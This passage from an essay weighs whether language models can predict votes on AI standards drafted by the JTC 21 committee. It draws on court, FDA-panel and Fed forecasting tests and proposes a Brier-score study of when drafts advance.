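The opposing argument is that language models don't need long voting records. A statistical model has too little to learn from if a committee has voted only seven times, but a language model can read the draft, the objections to it and what officials have said about it. The Thaler cases support this to some extent, since a reader learns more from the opinions than from a count of three defeats. The AI systems that matched expert forecasters in 2026 answered questions on many subjects, often without a long series of identical past decisions to rely on. The organizers haven't shown how those systems did on questions about regulators or standards in particular.

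Tests on committees are less encouraging. Stiglitz's model predicted case outcomes no better than always guessing "reverse" until it was given the questions from oral argument. The wording of presentations to FDA panels was only a weak guide to members' votes, and speeches led the Fed simulation to a wrong prediction about Lisa Cook. More text doesn't reliably improve predictions unless it shows what the voters think of the proposal in front of them.

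For an AI standard, the comments from national bodies are the text most likely to do that. The draft is easy to get, since DIN, the German standards body, sells the risk management draft from €173.40. But a model given the draft without the comments is in much the same position as Stiglitz's model given the briefs without the argument.

People inside the process can see the comments. Luxembourg alone has 28 national delegates for AI standards, and any of them could in principle ask a language model which of 1,288 comments call for technical changes and which countries are making the same objection. The answers would help them predict the next vote and probably how long the revision would take. JTC 21's confidentiality rules might stop delegates from putting the comments into a commercial product. Nobody appears to have published a test of the idea.

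Outsiders could test how well models predict when draft standards will advance. JTC 21 had 35 standards in development in July 2026, and public catalogs, such as iTeh's, show when each draft reaches a new stage. Every three months, researchers could ask a model for the probability that each draft will advance before the next round, then compare its Brier score with that of a baseline forecast based only on how often drafts have advanced in the past. Thirty-five drafts would give about 140 forecasts a year, more than twice the number of cases in a Supreme Court term. These would provide less evidence than 140 independent forecasts, though, because a single cause, such as a slow review by the Commission, can delay many drafts at once.
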